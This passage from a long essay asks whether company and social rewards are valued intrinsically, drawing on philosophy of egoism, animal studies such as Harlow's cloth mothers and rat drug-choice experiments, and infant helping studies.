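A bigger worry is how broad the theory is. By its measures, prompt payment made people more intrinsically motivated to read, and Fishbach and Woolley accept that a gambler, or an employee thrilled by an approaching bonus, can also be intrinsically motivated. They even describe opioid addiction as a fusion between taking the medicine and feeling well. Used this way, the word "intrinsic" no longer distinguishes love of the work from love of the bonus. Working for praise could also become intrinsic if the praise came quickly and often enough.

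A later formulation of intrinsic motivation, in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains*, is that people cannot "mentally or temporally" separate the benefits from the pursuit. A benefit can meet the temporal condition without meeting the mental one. Suppose a lonely man starts a conversation in a queue and feels better the moment the stranger answers, so no time separates the benefit from the activity. He may still know that he wants relief from loneliness and that any stranger would do. An experiment that changes only the timing of a benefit can't distinguish him from someone who likes talking to strangers.

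### A person as something to learn about

Berlyne's criterion is based only on comparisons between pieces of information. By that criterion, another person can be intrinsically interesting as a source of novelty, surprise or learning. However, a drive towards people *as such* is internal but extrinsic, like the robot's reward for detecting faces.

Few engineers have built the intrinsic version, though *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes one system that used its own errors in predicting social events as the reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan also allow for rewards based on competence, in which an agent sets itself a goal and compares its result with that goal. For example, a baby learning to make her father laugh succeeds or fails at each attempt, and she gets better at it. On the collative view, this can be intrinsically motivating, and learning to ring an equally unreliable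 bell would be just as motivating.

People may well be a baby's best source of rewards for learning, since they react to what she does and keep changing as she learns. Much of what looks like love of company could therefore be love of learning. If it were only love of learning, she should lose interest in people once she could predict them, as the robot in the earlier example lost interest when its reward for learning progress fell to zero.

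Friendship doesn't fit that pattern. Matyjek and colleagues note that people find novelty rewarding in non-social things, but may find familiar faces more rewarding than strangers' faces. Oudeyer and Kaplan could reply that they count a preference for familiar situations as intrinsic too. But then any equally familiar face should be just as rewarding. The caller has seen the man at the post office every week for ten years, but she doesn't ring him on Sundays. If it matters that the face belongs to *this* person, her interest depends on what the face means to her, which makes it extrinsic on the collative view.

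"Extrinsic" is not a criticism here. It doesn't imply that she wants her friend for the sake of something else.

### "You only do it for the satisfaction"

Psychological egoism is an old objection to the idea of valuing people as ends. On this view, the caller rings because it makes her feel good, and the neighbour brings soup because she would feel bad if she stayed at home. According to the objection, each of them really wants her own satisfaction, and the other person is a means to it.

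If the objection works, it also applies to crosswords, so it gives no reason to treat people differently from puzzles. But it would also mean that people want nothing as an end except their own satisfaction.

The classic reply comes from the eighteenth-century clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. He distinguishes *self-love*, a general desire for one's own happiness, whatever it consists in, from *particular affections* such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of a friend. These affections aim at things outside us, such as food, a reputation, an enemy's ruin or a friend's good.

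Butler then argues that self-love can't be the only motive, because it depends on other desires. We enjoy swallowing food but not stones, because we have an appetite only for food. The pleasure of getting something depends on already wanting it. If a man wanted only to be happy, nothing he got could make him happy.

Butler agrees with the egoist that hunger and friendship are a person's own desires, and that the pleasure of satisfying them is that person's own. But he doesn't think this supports egoism, because a desire that I have is not necessarily a desire about me. If we call every action "self-love" because it comes from the agent's own inclination, then a man who calmly works out what will benefit him and a man who ruins himself to save a friend both act from self-love. We would then have to invent new words for the obvious difference between them.

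He adds that wanting another person to be happy is no stranger than wanting their esteem, and no less compatible with self-love, because both are desires for something in somebody else. People who find it natural that we crave approval have no good reason to be more suspicious of the idea that we might care about a friend's welfare.

The second argument seems to me decisive against an egoist who relies on whose desire it is. The first, about food and stones, is weaker. Some pleasures don't need a prior desire, as when the smell of lilac surprises someone who wasn't thinking about flowers. Even when a pleasure does depend on a desire, the desire may be for something wanted as a means.

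The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pressed that last point in their book *Unto Others* (1998). They define the dispute in terms of *ultimate* desires, meaning desires for something not merely as a means to something else. Egoism is the claim that all ultimate desires are about oneself, and altruism is the claim that some are about the good of others. Whether a helper is altruistic in this sense depends on what she ultimately wants, not on whether the desire is her own or she feels good afterwards. An egoist can also accept everything Butler observes about food, because someone's pleasure in eating can depend on his wanting the food even if he wants the food for the pleasure.

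Sober and Wilson didn't think that the psychological experiments of the time had settled whether people have altruistic ultimate desires, so they offered an evolutionary argument. A parent who helps only to end her own distress has to notice that her child is in danger, become distressed, and believe that helping will end the distress. If any of these steps fails, the child gets no help. A parent who also has an ultimate desire for the child to be safe has a second motive to help. Natural selection should favour the parent with both motives, because she helps more reliably. This makes altruistic desires plausible, but an egoist can reply that evolution might have made parental distress so dependable that a second motive would add very little.

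The egoist can also name a private benefit for any generous act, such as pride, relief from the sight of suffering, or escape from guilt. Even a soldier who dies for his comrades may have expected that he couldn't live with himself otherwise. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski reply in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* that not every consequence of an act is a motive for it. Their example is a schoolteacher who enjoys her pupils, her colleagues' respect, a decent salary and long summers. The summers are a real benefit, but that doesn't show that they are why she teaches. Similarly, the good feeling that follows a kind act might be the motive, or it might just be the feeling of getting what one wanted.

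If egoism can explain every possible act, it can't be tested. To make a testable claim, an egoist has to say which private benefit a helper is after. We can then ask whether she would accept that benefit without helping. The psychologist Daniel Batson built experiments on this idea, varying how easily people could get away from someone in distress. Butler offers another test. He observes that a person can get satisfaction from knowing that she *tried* to do good, or only from the good actually happening. A helper of the first sort should be content when her help fails through no fault of hers.

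Egoism is a problem only for the claim that people want one another's welfare as an end. Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation by inherent satisfactions, so someone who plays cards with friends purely because she enjoys playing with them is intrinsically motivated by their definition, even if she is a complete egoist.

### Five rewards, four criteria

The table applies the four criteria to five rewards. "Intrinsic" in the third column is shorthand for something a person seeks as an end.

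| Reward | Place of origin | Sought as an end | Means-ends fusion | Collative view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | Extrinsic | Usually a means to standing; can be an end | Low if it comes later, higher if it comes during the activity | Extrinsic |
| A caregiver's touch | Extrinsic | Intrinsic if the child wants the touch and not food or safety | High | Extrinsic |
| Play with a new partner | Extrinsic, though neither player simply provides it | Intrinsic if they play for the sake of playing | High | Intrinsic while there is something to learn |
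| Remembered approval | Unclear | Intrinsic if savoured; a means if used to steady the nerves | High if savoured | Extrinsic |
| Another's relief | Extrinsic | Intrinsic if wanted for the other's sake | Low for the helping, unless relief comes with it | Extrinsic |

Remembered approval is hard to classify by the place test because someone else gave the approval, perhaps years ago, but the person remembering it now produces the pleasure alone. It is easier to classify under the collative view. Oudeyer and Kaplan include imagined and past stimuli, so a memory can count as intrinsically rewarding, but this one does not because its appeal lies in what the words meant. Praise is the least settled case under the second criterion. Aristotle, as Korsgaard reads him, held that people choose honour both for itself and for the sake of happiness. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski suggest that praise for excellent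 teaching may belong to the activity of teaching in a way that general admiration does not.

The place test depends only on who or what delivers the reward. Experimenters can tell this from their own set-up, and learning how hard someone works for the reward, or why, would not change the result.

To test whether someone seeks a reward as an end, an experimenter can remove its further benefits, or supply them in another way, and see whether the person still wants the reward. For example, someone who keeps calling a friend after the friend has sold their car isn't calling to get lifts. When the reward is another person's relief, the experimenter can test whether the helper is equally satisfied when someone else provides the help, and whether she stays concerned when she could easily leave. These tests rule out only the hidden benefits that the experimenter thought of.

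An experimenter can test fusion by delaying an activity's benefit, or adding a second one, and then measuring whether people enjoy the activity less and drop it sooner when they are free to stop. If learning that a friend has useful contacts did not change how much people enjoyed the friend's company, that would count against the theory's account of friendship.

Testing the collative view requires a partner who has become predictable and an equally predictable object for comparison. If a child tires of both at the same rate, she was interested in what she could learn. If she keeps choosing the person, she also likes people for some other reason, and the experimenter still has to find out whether she likes them for themselves or for something they provide.

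## Animal experiments on the value of company

A monkey that seeks out other monkeys may like their company, or it may have learned that other monkeys come with food, warmth and safety. Under the second explanation, the learned-value view, company is a secondary reward, like money. This is hard to test in people, because somebody has fed, warmed and protected every infant who survives. With animals, an experimenter can control what feeds a newborn and whether it ever touches another member of its species.

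Harlow (1958), in *The Nature of Love*, wrote that psychologists and sociologists of his time usually held the learned-value view, that an infant comes to love his mother because she keeps relieving his hunger, thirst and pain. Harlow objected, as others did about exploration, that secondary rewards fade once the primary reward stops, whereas people go on loving their mothers long after weaning. This argument works less well for mothers than for exploration, because mothers usually go on supplying comfort, meals and money for years, so their pairing with other rewards continues.

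### Cloth and wire

Harlow's laboratory separated rhesus monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and bottle-fed them. The infants clung to the gauze nappies that lined their cages and threw tantrums when staff took the nappies away for cleaning. This gave Harlow the idea of building artificial mothers, one covered in soft terry cloth and the other made of bare wire mesh. Eight newborns each had access to both figures. Four got their milk from a bottle in the cloth figure's chest, and the other four from the wire figure. If infants become attached to whatever feeds them, the wire-fed monkeys should have preferred the wire figure.

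The infants preferred the cloth figure throughout 165 days of testing. The two groups drank the same amount and gained weight at the same rate, and according to Simply Psychology's *Harlow Monkey Experiment*, both often spent 17 to 18 hours a day on the cloth figure and little more than an hour on the wire one. As they grew, the wire-fed infants became less interested in the figure that fed them, the opposite of what learning by association predicts. In a second account, *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow added that they stayed on the wire figure only as long as they needed to feed.

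The time an infant spends on a figure is an imperfect measure of attachment. Some infants had a padded crib as well as a cloth figure, and they spent more time on the crib, probably because the figure sloped too steeply to sleep on. In a strange room, though, they clearly preferred the figure. Harlow therefore also watched where infants went when they were afraid. When they were shown a mechanical bear beating a drum, they ran to the cloth figure, regardless of which figure had fed them, and after rubbing against it they turned to look at the bear. In an unfamiliar room, they explored if the cloth figure was there and kept returning to it. Without it they crouched, rocked and screamed, and the wire figure helped no more than an empty room. The cloth figure had never protected a monkey from anything, so the infants can't have learned from experience that it kept danger away.

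The experiments are strong evidence against the feeding version of the learned-value view, even with only eight monkeys. They are weaker evidence about the value of company, because a cloth cylinder offers at most presence and touch, while a friend might also play, respond or approve.

Still, the infants wanted more than a soft surface. A loose cloth nappy lay in the strange room throughout, but clutching it never calmed them. When Harlow put the cloth figure inside a clear plastic box, infants that could see it but not touch it were almost as calm as when they could hold it. The sight of the figure presumably reassured them because they had held it so often. If so, seeing it was a reward they had learned through touch rather than milk.

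Only one of these tests let infants see another live monkey. Harlow put infants in a dim box where they could press a lever to open a window briefly. Those raised with both figures pressed as much to see the cloth figure as to see another infant, and no more for the wire figure than for an empty chamber. Infants raised with no figure were equally uninterested in the cloth and wire figures, and more interested in another monkey. Harlow had also denied these infants physical contact with other monkeys, so they had little chance to learn that monkeys bring milk or comfort. But unlike the figures, a live monkey moves, so curiosity could explain the difference. A moving toy would have been a fairer comparison.

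### The caregiver as regulator

In 2018 the psychologist Shir Atzil and colleagues argued for the modern version of the learned-value view, in which infants come to value caregivers because caregivers regulate their bodies, not just because they provide milk. A newborn can't feed itself, keep itself warm or calm itself down. The caregiver does all three, and the infant learns that the caregiver's smell, voice and face come before its body returns to balance. On this account the caregiver becomes rewarding through learning, but so early and so thoroughly that the reward looks inborn. Stijovic and colleagues contrast this position with the view that people are biologically predisposed to like happy faces and touch.

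Harlow's main result is compatible with Atzil and colleagues' theory, because clinging may itself regulate an infant's body. The wire figure supplied milk but didn't calm the infants. Harlow observed that newborn monkeys in bare wire cages barely survived their first five days unless they had something to cling to. His observations about heat fit the theory less well. Infants left a heated pad for an unheated cloth figure, and heating the figure didn't make it more attractive. Harlow warned that his laboratory was always warm and that a cold room might have given a different result.

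The theory would be too broad to test if it counted every comfort as regulation, because any touch an infant enjoys would then qualify. A testable version would name a bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, and predict that an infant will not come to value a companion who has never affected that variable. The motherless monkeys at the window are a problem for this version, since no other monkey had regulated anything for them after their first hours. A defender could answer that wanting to look at a monkey is very different from being attached to one.

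Those monkeys' later behavior fits the theory better. After about eight months, Harlow gave four of them both figures. They were afraid at first, but within days they were spending eight to ten hours a day on the cloth figure and less than one on the wire. That was still little more than half the time spent on the cloth figure by infants raised with it. The four also soon lost interest in it after a separation, whereas infants who had known it from birth still responded to it after 18 months apart. Early experience clearly matters for attachment, as Atzil and colleagues would expect. However, the same pattern would appear if the tendency to attach were inborn but needed early contact to develop. Harlow preferred this explanation and compared his monkeys to ducklings, which follow the first moving thing they see only if they see it soon after hatching.

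### Juice for a picture

Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005), in *Monkeys Pay Per View*, measured how much juice adult male rhesus monkeys would give up to see pictures of one another. The monkeys were thirsty because they earned about 80% of their daily fluid in the experiment. On each trial, a monkey looked at a square in the middle of a screen until two more appeared on opposite sides of it. When the middle square disappeared, he chose one of the other two by looking at it. One gave him only juice, and the other gave him juice and a picture, shown for less than a second. The experimenters changed the amounts of juice every 30 trials and the type of picture every 150.

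The value of a picture is the difference in juice at which the monkey chooses the two squares equally often. Suppose he does so when the juice valve opens for 155 milliseconds at the plain square and 145 at the picture square. He is giving up 10 milliseconds of juice, about 7% of the average reward, to see the picture. If the picture square has to give more juice than the plain square before he chooses it half the time, the picture's value is negative.

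The monkeys gave up juice to see females' hindquarters and the faces of high-status monkeys, but they needed extra juice to look at low-status faces. The difference was about 10% of the juice. Judging by how the monkeys responded to different amounts of juice, they would have detected a difference that size about 70% of the time. All four monkeys showed the same pattern, and the pictures' brightness, contrast, size and redness didn't explain it.

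Neither of the two monkeys in the main experiment valued the social pictures as a whole above a plain grey square, so this isn't evidence that monkeys find other monkeys rewarding in general. The value of a picture depended on who was in it. Deaner and colleagues explain this by the usefulness of information, since powerful males and fertile females affect a male's prospects far more than low-ranking monkeys do. The monkeys couldn't act on anything they learned from the pictures during the session, so they may have sought them without any further purpose at the time, even if usefulness explains why such pictures appeal to monkeys.

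The results also depend on how preference is measured. Once a picture was on the screen, the monkeys looked at high-status and low-status faces for equally long, although they had given up more to see the high-status ones. A stare is a threat among rhesus monkeys, so a monkey may want to glance at a powerful male without wanting to keep looking. Preferences also vary between monkeys. In *The use of preferred social stimuli as rewards for rhesus macaques*, two of four monkeys looked longest at female hindquarters and one at male faces, while the fourth preferred scrambled images to either.

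Pictures are useful because they remove touch and warmth from the comparison, but these experiments can't test the learned-value view. Deaner and colleagues' monkeys had grown up in social groups and lived with cage-mates whose rank they knew, so they'd had years to learn which monkeys could hurt them and which were worth watching.

### Bedding that recalls company

Panksepp and Lahvis (2007), in *Social reward among juvenile mice*, developed a test called *social conditioned place preference*, which measures how much an animal likes a place where it has had company. At about three weeks old, four littermates spent 24 hours together in a cage with one kind of bedding, such as aspen shavings. Each mouse then spent 24 hours alone in a cage with another kind, such as paper. The mice alternated between the two for ten days, with food and water always available. Finally, each mouse explored an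 arena alone for 30 minutes, with fresh aspen at one end and fresh paper at the other. Its score was the seconds it spent on the company bedding minus the seconds it spent on the isolation bedding.

Mice of the common laboratory strain B6 spent about 370 seconds longer on the company bedding. Two other strains also had a clear preference, but a fourth, BALB, had almost none. When one bedding was paired with food and the other with a day's hunger, BALB mice came to prefer the food bedding as strongly as the other strains did, so their weak preference for the company bedding was not simply due to poor learning.

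Panksepp and Lahvis then swapped litters between B6 and BALB mothers within 12 hours of birth. B6 mice raised by BALB mothers still came to prefer the company bedding, and BALB mice raised by B6 mothers still didn't. Genes therefore influence how much a young mouse values company, which counts against any theory that the value of company depends on upbringing alone. But Atzil and colleagues' theory can allow for inherited differences, because genes might affect how much a mouse suffers from cold or fear, and therefore how much it learns from being looked after. Every mouse in the experiment also grew up in a nest with a mother and siblings, so even the swapped mice received warmth and milk from other mice.

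A further experiment tested whether the mice liked company or disliked being alone. It added a third bedding, so that the arena could contain one familiar bedding and one new one. Mice spent about 115 seconds more on company bedding than on new bedding, and about 240 seconds more on new bedding than on isolation bedding. These differences add up to 355 seconds, close to the original 370. By this measure, avoiding isolation accounted for about two-thirds of the preference and approaching company for about a third.

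Even the smaller part came from mice that had just spent 24 hours alone. When Panksepp and Lahvis tested mice straight after a day in company, the average preference was only 50 seconds, too little to distinguish from none. This result fits two explanations. Company may be rewarding only as relief from being alone, or the mice may have had enough company for the moment, just as a well-fed mouse might ignore a place where it had once found food.

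Warmth could also explain the preference. The colony room was about 21°C, which is cool for a mouse, and four mice in a nest can keep one another warm. Novelty is a less likely explanation because these companions were littermates.

Later experiments used a stricter procedure. In *Affiliative Behavior, Ultrasonic Communication and Social Reward Are Influenced by Genetic Variation*, control mice met their group as often as the other mice did, but in a separate enclosure, so they couldn't associate company with either test bedding. In *Establishment of a social conditioned place preference paradigm*, adult female mice came to prefer a bedding associated with their sisters. The change was statistically reliable for beech bedding but not for cellulose. However, the changes for the two beddings did not differ reliably from each other, so 16 mice per bedding were probably too few to measure the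 effect precisely.

### Working for a partner

Pressing a lever takes a mouse more effort than walking across an arena, and an experimenter can increase the number of presses required. In *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice*, mice first learned to press for food and then pressed for access to a partner, as the requirement rose from one press to six. Other mice pressed for access to an empty chamber. This control matters because exploring can be rewarding in itself, so a mouse might press to open a door even with no partner behind it.

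Rats work harder for company when they have been living alone. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) found that rats living in groups pressed about 13.5 times per session for an unfamiliar partner, while rats that had lived alone for at least two weeks pressed about 31 times. The group-housed rats pressed even though they already lived with other rats. An animal may also work for contact that it doesn't enjoy. Panksepp and Lahvis cite a finding that adult female mice work hard to reach another mouse whether the meeting is friendly, hostile or sexual, which fits wanting contact better than liking it.

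The best-known result of this kind comes from *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (Venniro, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), in which rats chose between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. The rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), an account by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, where the researchers worked. They did so even after many days of taking methamphetamine. The result held for both sexes, at different drug doses, and in rats that lived in groups between tests. Delaying the meeting or punishing the rat for choosing it weakened the preference.

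The choice also affected later craving. Rats that had given up methamphetamine for a partner pressed for the drug about 20 times in half an hour on the first day without it, and about as often two weeks later. When the experimenters had instead taken the drug away, presses rose from between 15 and 25 to more than 30.

Choosing a partner over heroin is weak evidence that an animal strongly values company, because animals seem to prefer many things to a drug when they can have only one of the two. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment in which 94% of animals, after sampling both several times, preferred water sweetened with saccharin to intravenous cocaine. That preference doesn't show that saccharin is one of a rat's deepest needs.

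The result was reversed when the drug was alcohol: Augier and colleagues' rats chose it over a partner about 96% of the time, whether they lived in groups or alone. The experimenters then increased the number of presses required for alcohol while keeping the requirement for a partner at two. Isolated rats became indifferent between the two only when alcohol required 28 presses, and group-housed rats still preferred alcohol at 32. Yet in earlier work by the same laboratory, only about 15% of Wistar rats chose alcohol over saccharin. The value of company relative to a drug evidently depends on the drug and the procedure, so the claim that rats prefer company to drugs is too general.

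*What does a dollar mean to you?*, a proposal for using personal rewards in addiction treatment, treats such experiments as support for the power of intrinsic rewards. It contrasts socially oriented rewards with "primary extrinsic rewards" such as food and drugs. But how strongly an animal prefers something doesn't show why it prefers it. A rat that only wanted to escape boredom might press to open the door just as often as one that wanted the other rat. A rat can also want sugar water a great deal, though no one would call that motive intrinsic.

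### Taking the partner apart

To find out whether animals value a partner's company itself, an experimenter has to rule out other reasons for seeking it. Harlow's window and the pictures used by Deaner and colleagues excluded touch and warmth. Panksepp and Lahvis used familiar littermates, which made novelty a less likely motive. Venniro and colleagues tested group-housed rats, so long isolation can't explain their choices. Zernig, Kummer and Prast (2013), in *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine*, designed their comparison to exclude sexual attraction and differences in rank.

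No single alternative explains all these results, so company is unlikely to matter to animals only as a source of food, or only as a source of heat. But together, the results don't prove that any animal values a partner apart from all those benefits. Each experiment rules out some explanations and leaves others open, and the species and rewards differ between experiments. The monkey at the window might be curious, for example, and the group-housed rat might want to touch or play.

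Barriers between animals can make the comparison more precise, for example by preventing huddling. Panksepp and Lahvis cite a study in which low-ranking mice preferred to be near a familiar dominant mouse as long as a barrier limited fighting. A stricter experiment would keep well-housed animals in a warm room and let them work for access to a familiar partner, a warm, soft, moving dummy or an empty chamber. If they worked harder for the partner than for the dummy, touch, warmth and movement alone would not explain the difference. But the partner might still offer better play, or more to learn about, than any dummy could.

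### Oxytocin, serotonin and the nucleus accumbens

Neuroscientists have used the bedding test to find out how company reinforces behaviour. In *Social reward requires coordinated activity of accumbens oxytocin and 5HT*, Dölen, Darvishzadeh and colleagues (2013) studied the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that helps process many kinds of reward. They focused on two chemical messengers: oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour in many mammals, and serotonin (the title's "5HT").

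When the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in the accumbens with a drug, mice no longer came to prefer the company bedding. *Autism Spectrum Disorders and Drug Addiction* explains that this preference depended on receptors on the endings of nerve fibres from the dorsal raphe nucleus, a region further back in the brain that supplies serotonin. Deleting the receptors there abolished the preference, whereas deleting them from the accumbens cells did not impair it. Blocking one type of serotonin receptor, 5-HT1B, in the accumbens also abolished the preference. Company probably releases oxytocin, which acts on the serotonin fibres, and serotonin then produces a lasting change in the signals that accumbens cells receive.

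Oxytocin also acts in another part of the reward system, the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine cells. Hung, Neuner and colleagues (2017) found in *Gating of social reward by oxytocin in the ventral tegmental area* that social reward required oxytocin release there. The oxytocin cells they recorded from in the hypothalamus became more active during social contact.

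In these experiments, researchers removed a receptor and the preference disappeared, which shows that the preference depends on the receptor. Recording brain activity during an encounter would not have shown this. But the companions were also warm, soft and a relief from solitude, and the pathway could carry the value of any of these. The experiments also don't show whether the value is inborn or learned, because a learned reward needs a mechanism in the brain too.

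*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, published in 2026, describes an experiment that activated the cells directly. Rats came to prefer a place where they had met juvenile rats, and learned to work for access to them. The researchers then identified neurons that had been active during these meetings and let the rats stimulate them. The rats worked for the stimulation even when no companion was offered as a reward. In Barto's terms, they were working for the reward signal without the reward. This is good evidence that the cells can reinforce behaviour, but a rat that works for the stimulation may still normally want the other rat.

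## Experiments with infants and young children

Harlow tested the learned-value view by raising monkeys with wire figures for mothers. Researchers can't ethically do this with human babies, but they can test babies who have had little time to learn. With toddlers, they can offer a reward for helping and then withdraw it, or have a playmate suddenly stop playing, and observe how the child responds.

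### The first months

Newborns turn their heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow the same features jumbled up. In an experiment by Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2002), babies two to five days old also looked longer at a face whose eyes met theirs than at one that looked away. Babies this young have had few chances to learn to associate faces with milk. But Atzil and colleagues could accept both findings, because babies may look at something without enjoying it, and a built-in tendency to look at faces would help a baby learn quickly who feeds and calms her.

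If newborns also copied people, that would suggest an interest in doing things with them. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) cites reports that babies only 45 minutes old make strenuous efforts to copy an adult who sticks out his tongue. Other researchers have failed to reproduce such results. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, and the babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing something else. Defenders of newborn imitation blamed the procedure, and found signs of tongue-copying when they reanalysed the data. But babies also stick out their tongues in response to music and flashing lights, so even a real increase in tongue-poking after seeing an adult do it might only be excitement.

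The evidence from babies aged two or three months is better. The psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen observed mothers and babies interacting face to face. As Fernando and colleagues describe his findings, the mother tries to catch the baby's eye, mirrors the baby's expressions, and holds back when the baby is ready to make a sound. Trevarthen thought babies from birth see other people as having intentions, while Kenneth Kaye thought parents create this understanding by treating babies as if they already had it. Watching the exchanges can't settle the disagreement, because a skilled mother can turn almost anything a baby does into part of a conversation.

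In the *still-face* procedure of Edward Tronick and colleagues (1978), a mother who has been playing with her baby stops responding and holds a neutral expression. The baby becomes very distressed even though the mother is still there, so her presence alone is not enough for the baby at that moment. A frozen face might be alarming in itself, but Fernando and colleagues also cite an experiment in which babies became upset when a video link delayed their mother's responses. Her face still moved and smiled, but no longer in reply to them.

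By this age, babies have had weeks to learn how their mothers usually respond, so their distress could also come from losing control over something interesting. A baby who has learned to shake a mobile by kicking might fuss when it stops moving, and her fussing wouldn't be evidence of a social motive. Daniel Stern's account of infancy suggests how an interest in control and an interest in people might be related. In the first months, babies attend most to events that follow their own movements very predictably. After about three months, they turn to events that follow less predictably, as other people's responses do. That would fit the idea that babies value people partly as something to learn about.

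### Paying people for what they already enjoy

Toddlers can't explain why they help someone, so psychologists test their motivation indirectly, using the *overjustification effect*. In this effect, people lose interest in an activity they enjoy once they have received rewards for it and the rewards stop.

Edward Deci introduced the test in experiments in 1971. In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico describe how 24 participants worked on spatial puzzles in three sessions on different days. Deci measured their interest by the free-choice method, secretly timing how long they kept working on the puzzles during an eight-minute break in the first and last sessions. Half the participants were a control group. The others earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session and were then told that the money had run out.

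Behaviourists would have expected the paid participants to return to their original level once the payments ended. Deci predicted that they would fall below it, because they would have come to see the puzzles as something they did for money. Both groups spent less time on the puzzles in the last session than in the first, but the drop was larger in the paid group. With so few participants, the difference was only marginally significant.

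Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied children aged three to five who already liked drawing. Some children drew for a reward they expected, some got a surprise reward afterwards, and some got nothing. Only those who had expected the reward drew less later on. The surprise reward didn't reduce children's interest, so the loss seems to have come from drawing in order to get a reward rather than from receiving one.

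The effect can serve as a test of intrinsic motivation because people can lose interest only in something that already interested them. Payment can even increase interest in a dull task. But the test doesn't show what interested them. A child who draws less after being paid may have loved drawing itself or the feeling of being good at it. The effect also doesn't always occur. Feingold and Mahoney (1975) gave children tokens for a play activity and found no loss of interest afterwards.

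Praise seems to work differently from money. In another of Deci's experiments, participants heard that they had done very well, or that a puzzle they had failed was hard. Their interest held up over the sessions, while the control group's declined. Deci proposed that payment makes people feel controlled, whereas praise of this kind makes them feel competent. The groups were again small and had differed in interest from the start.

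Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014), in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, compared money and praise in 64 adults while scanning their brains. Everyone did three rounds of 40 puzzles, finding the differences between two versions of a modern painting. In the second round, 22 people earned €1 for each correct answer, 23 saw the words "Very well done! Way to go!", and 19 learned only whether they were right. In the third round, everyone learned only whether they were right.

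Performance didn't differ reliably between the groups, although the paid group should have done worse than the control group in the last round if payment undermined interest. Scores rose significantly from the first round to the third only in the praised group, and this rise wasn't significantly larger than the change in the other groups. All three groups rated the puzzles as about equally fun. The scans also showed no undermining effect of money. The anterior striatum and midbrain, parts of the brain's reward system, responded more strongly to success while people were earning money, but the response didn't drop when the payments stopped. In the praised group, this response increased after the praise stopped.

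This was a weaker test than Deci's, because someone lying in a scanner has nothing else to do, and a bored person can still answer carefully. The praise also came from a computer, so it may not have been a social reward under the strict definition that requires another person's intention. The experiment supports the claim that praise does no harm, but gives little evidence that it makes people enjoy a task more.

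### Cubes for helping

In *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) applied the test to helping. An experimenter sat at a desk writing, or throwing paper balls into a basket, and dropped something on the floor. She then reached for it unsuccessfully. For the first 15 seconds she looked only at the object. If the child hadn't helped by then, she named the object and looked back and forth between it and the child.

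Each child had to help five times before moving on to the main test. The experimenter's response each time depended on the child's group. In one group, she held out a toy cube in advance and said the child would get it for helping. The children valued these cubes because they could drop them into a machine that jingled. In another group, she thanked and praised the child by name. In the neutral group, she took the object and went on with her work without a word.

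In the main test, each child had nine more chances to help, now with no cubes or praise for anyone. Children had helped almost every time in a pilot, so the experimenters made helping harder by placing a light-up musical toy in the opposite corner. In about three-quarters of the trials, the child was playing with the toy when the object fell.

| Earlier response to helping | Trials with help in the main test |
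| --- | --- |
| Toy cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

The children who had earned cubes helped in about five of the nine trials, compared with eight in the neutral group. Only two children stopped helping entirely, and both had earned cubes. The difference between the praised and neutral groups was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

These figures describe children who were already willing to help. Of 54 toddlers, eight wouldn't leave their parents, five never helped, and five helped too rarely to reach the main test, leaving twelve in each group. The experiment also had no equivalent of Lepper's surprise group, so the results don't show whether a child had come to see helping as a way to earn cubes or was simply disappointed that the cubes had stopped.

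Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found a similar effect on sharing in two studies with 96 children altogether. A child and a bee puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, but the child got three marbles and the puppet only one. In the first study, the puppet either offered a small gift for a marble, praised the child for sharing, or did neither. Once the gifts stopped, the children who had received them shared less than the others. They were also the least generous when dividing six stickers with the puppet.

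The puppet had announced that it would give no more gifts, although the box was still full of them, so the children might have been retaliating. In the second study, the experimenter gave the rewards instead, and the negative effect remained. This makes retaliation an unlikely explanation, but the children's disappointment could still explain the effect.

These studies extend the original to a new age and a new behaviour, and share an author with it. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata, 2024) came closer to repeating the original procedure, with four-year-olds picking up fallen objects, and reported that no rewarded child stopped helping. That can't confirm the original effect, because most of the rewarded toddlers in 2008 also kept helping, but less often.

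The neutral group is evidence against the idea that toddlers help for approval. Those children had helped five times without being thanked, and then left an attractive toy to help eight times out of nine. Children who had been praised didn't help more often. Toddlers may still have learned to help for approval at home, where parents often thank them, and a habit built up over months needn't fade in half an hour. A parent was also in the room, though only as a passive observer. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) cites experiments that make this explanation less convincing, in which toddlers helped whether or not anyone was there to encourage them, and even when the person who needed help was facing away and hadn't noticed that she needed it.

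Approval matters more to older children. Ulber and colleagues cite a study in which children aged five to eight gave more of their winnings to poor children if someone had earlier praised them for giving. So an adult's generosity may depend on reputation even if a toddler's doesn't.

These experiments don't show that toddlers care about the person at the desk. Many toddlers enjoy picking things up and handing them over. If fetching is a game to them, rewarding it could reduce their interest in it, just as rewards reduced children's interest in drawing.

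### Wanting to help, or wanting the person to be helped

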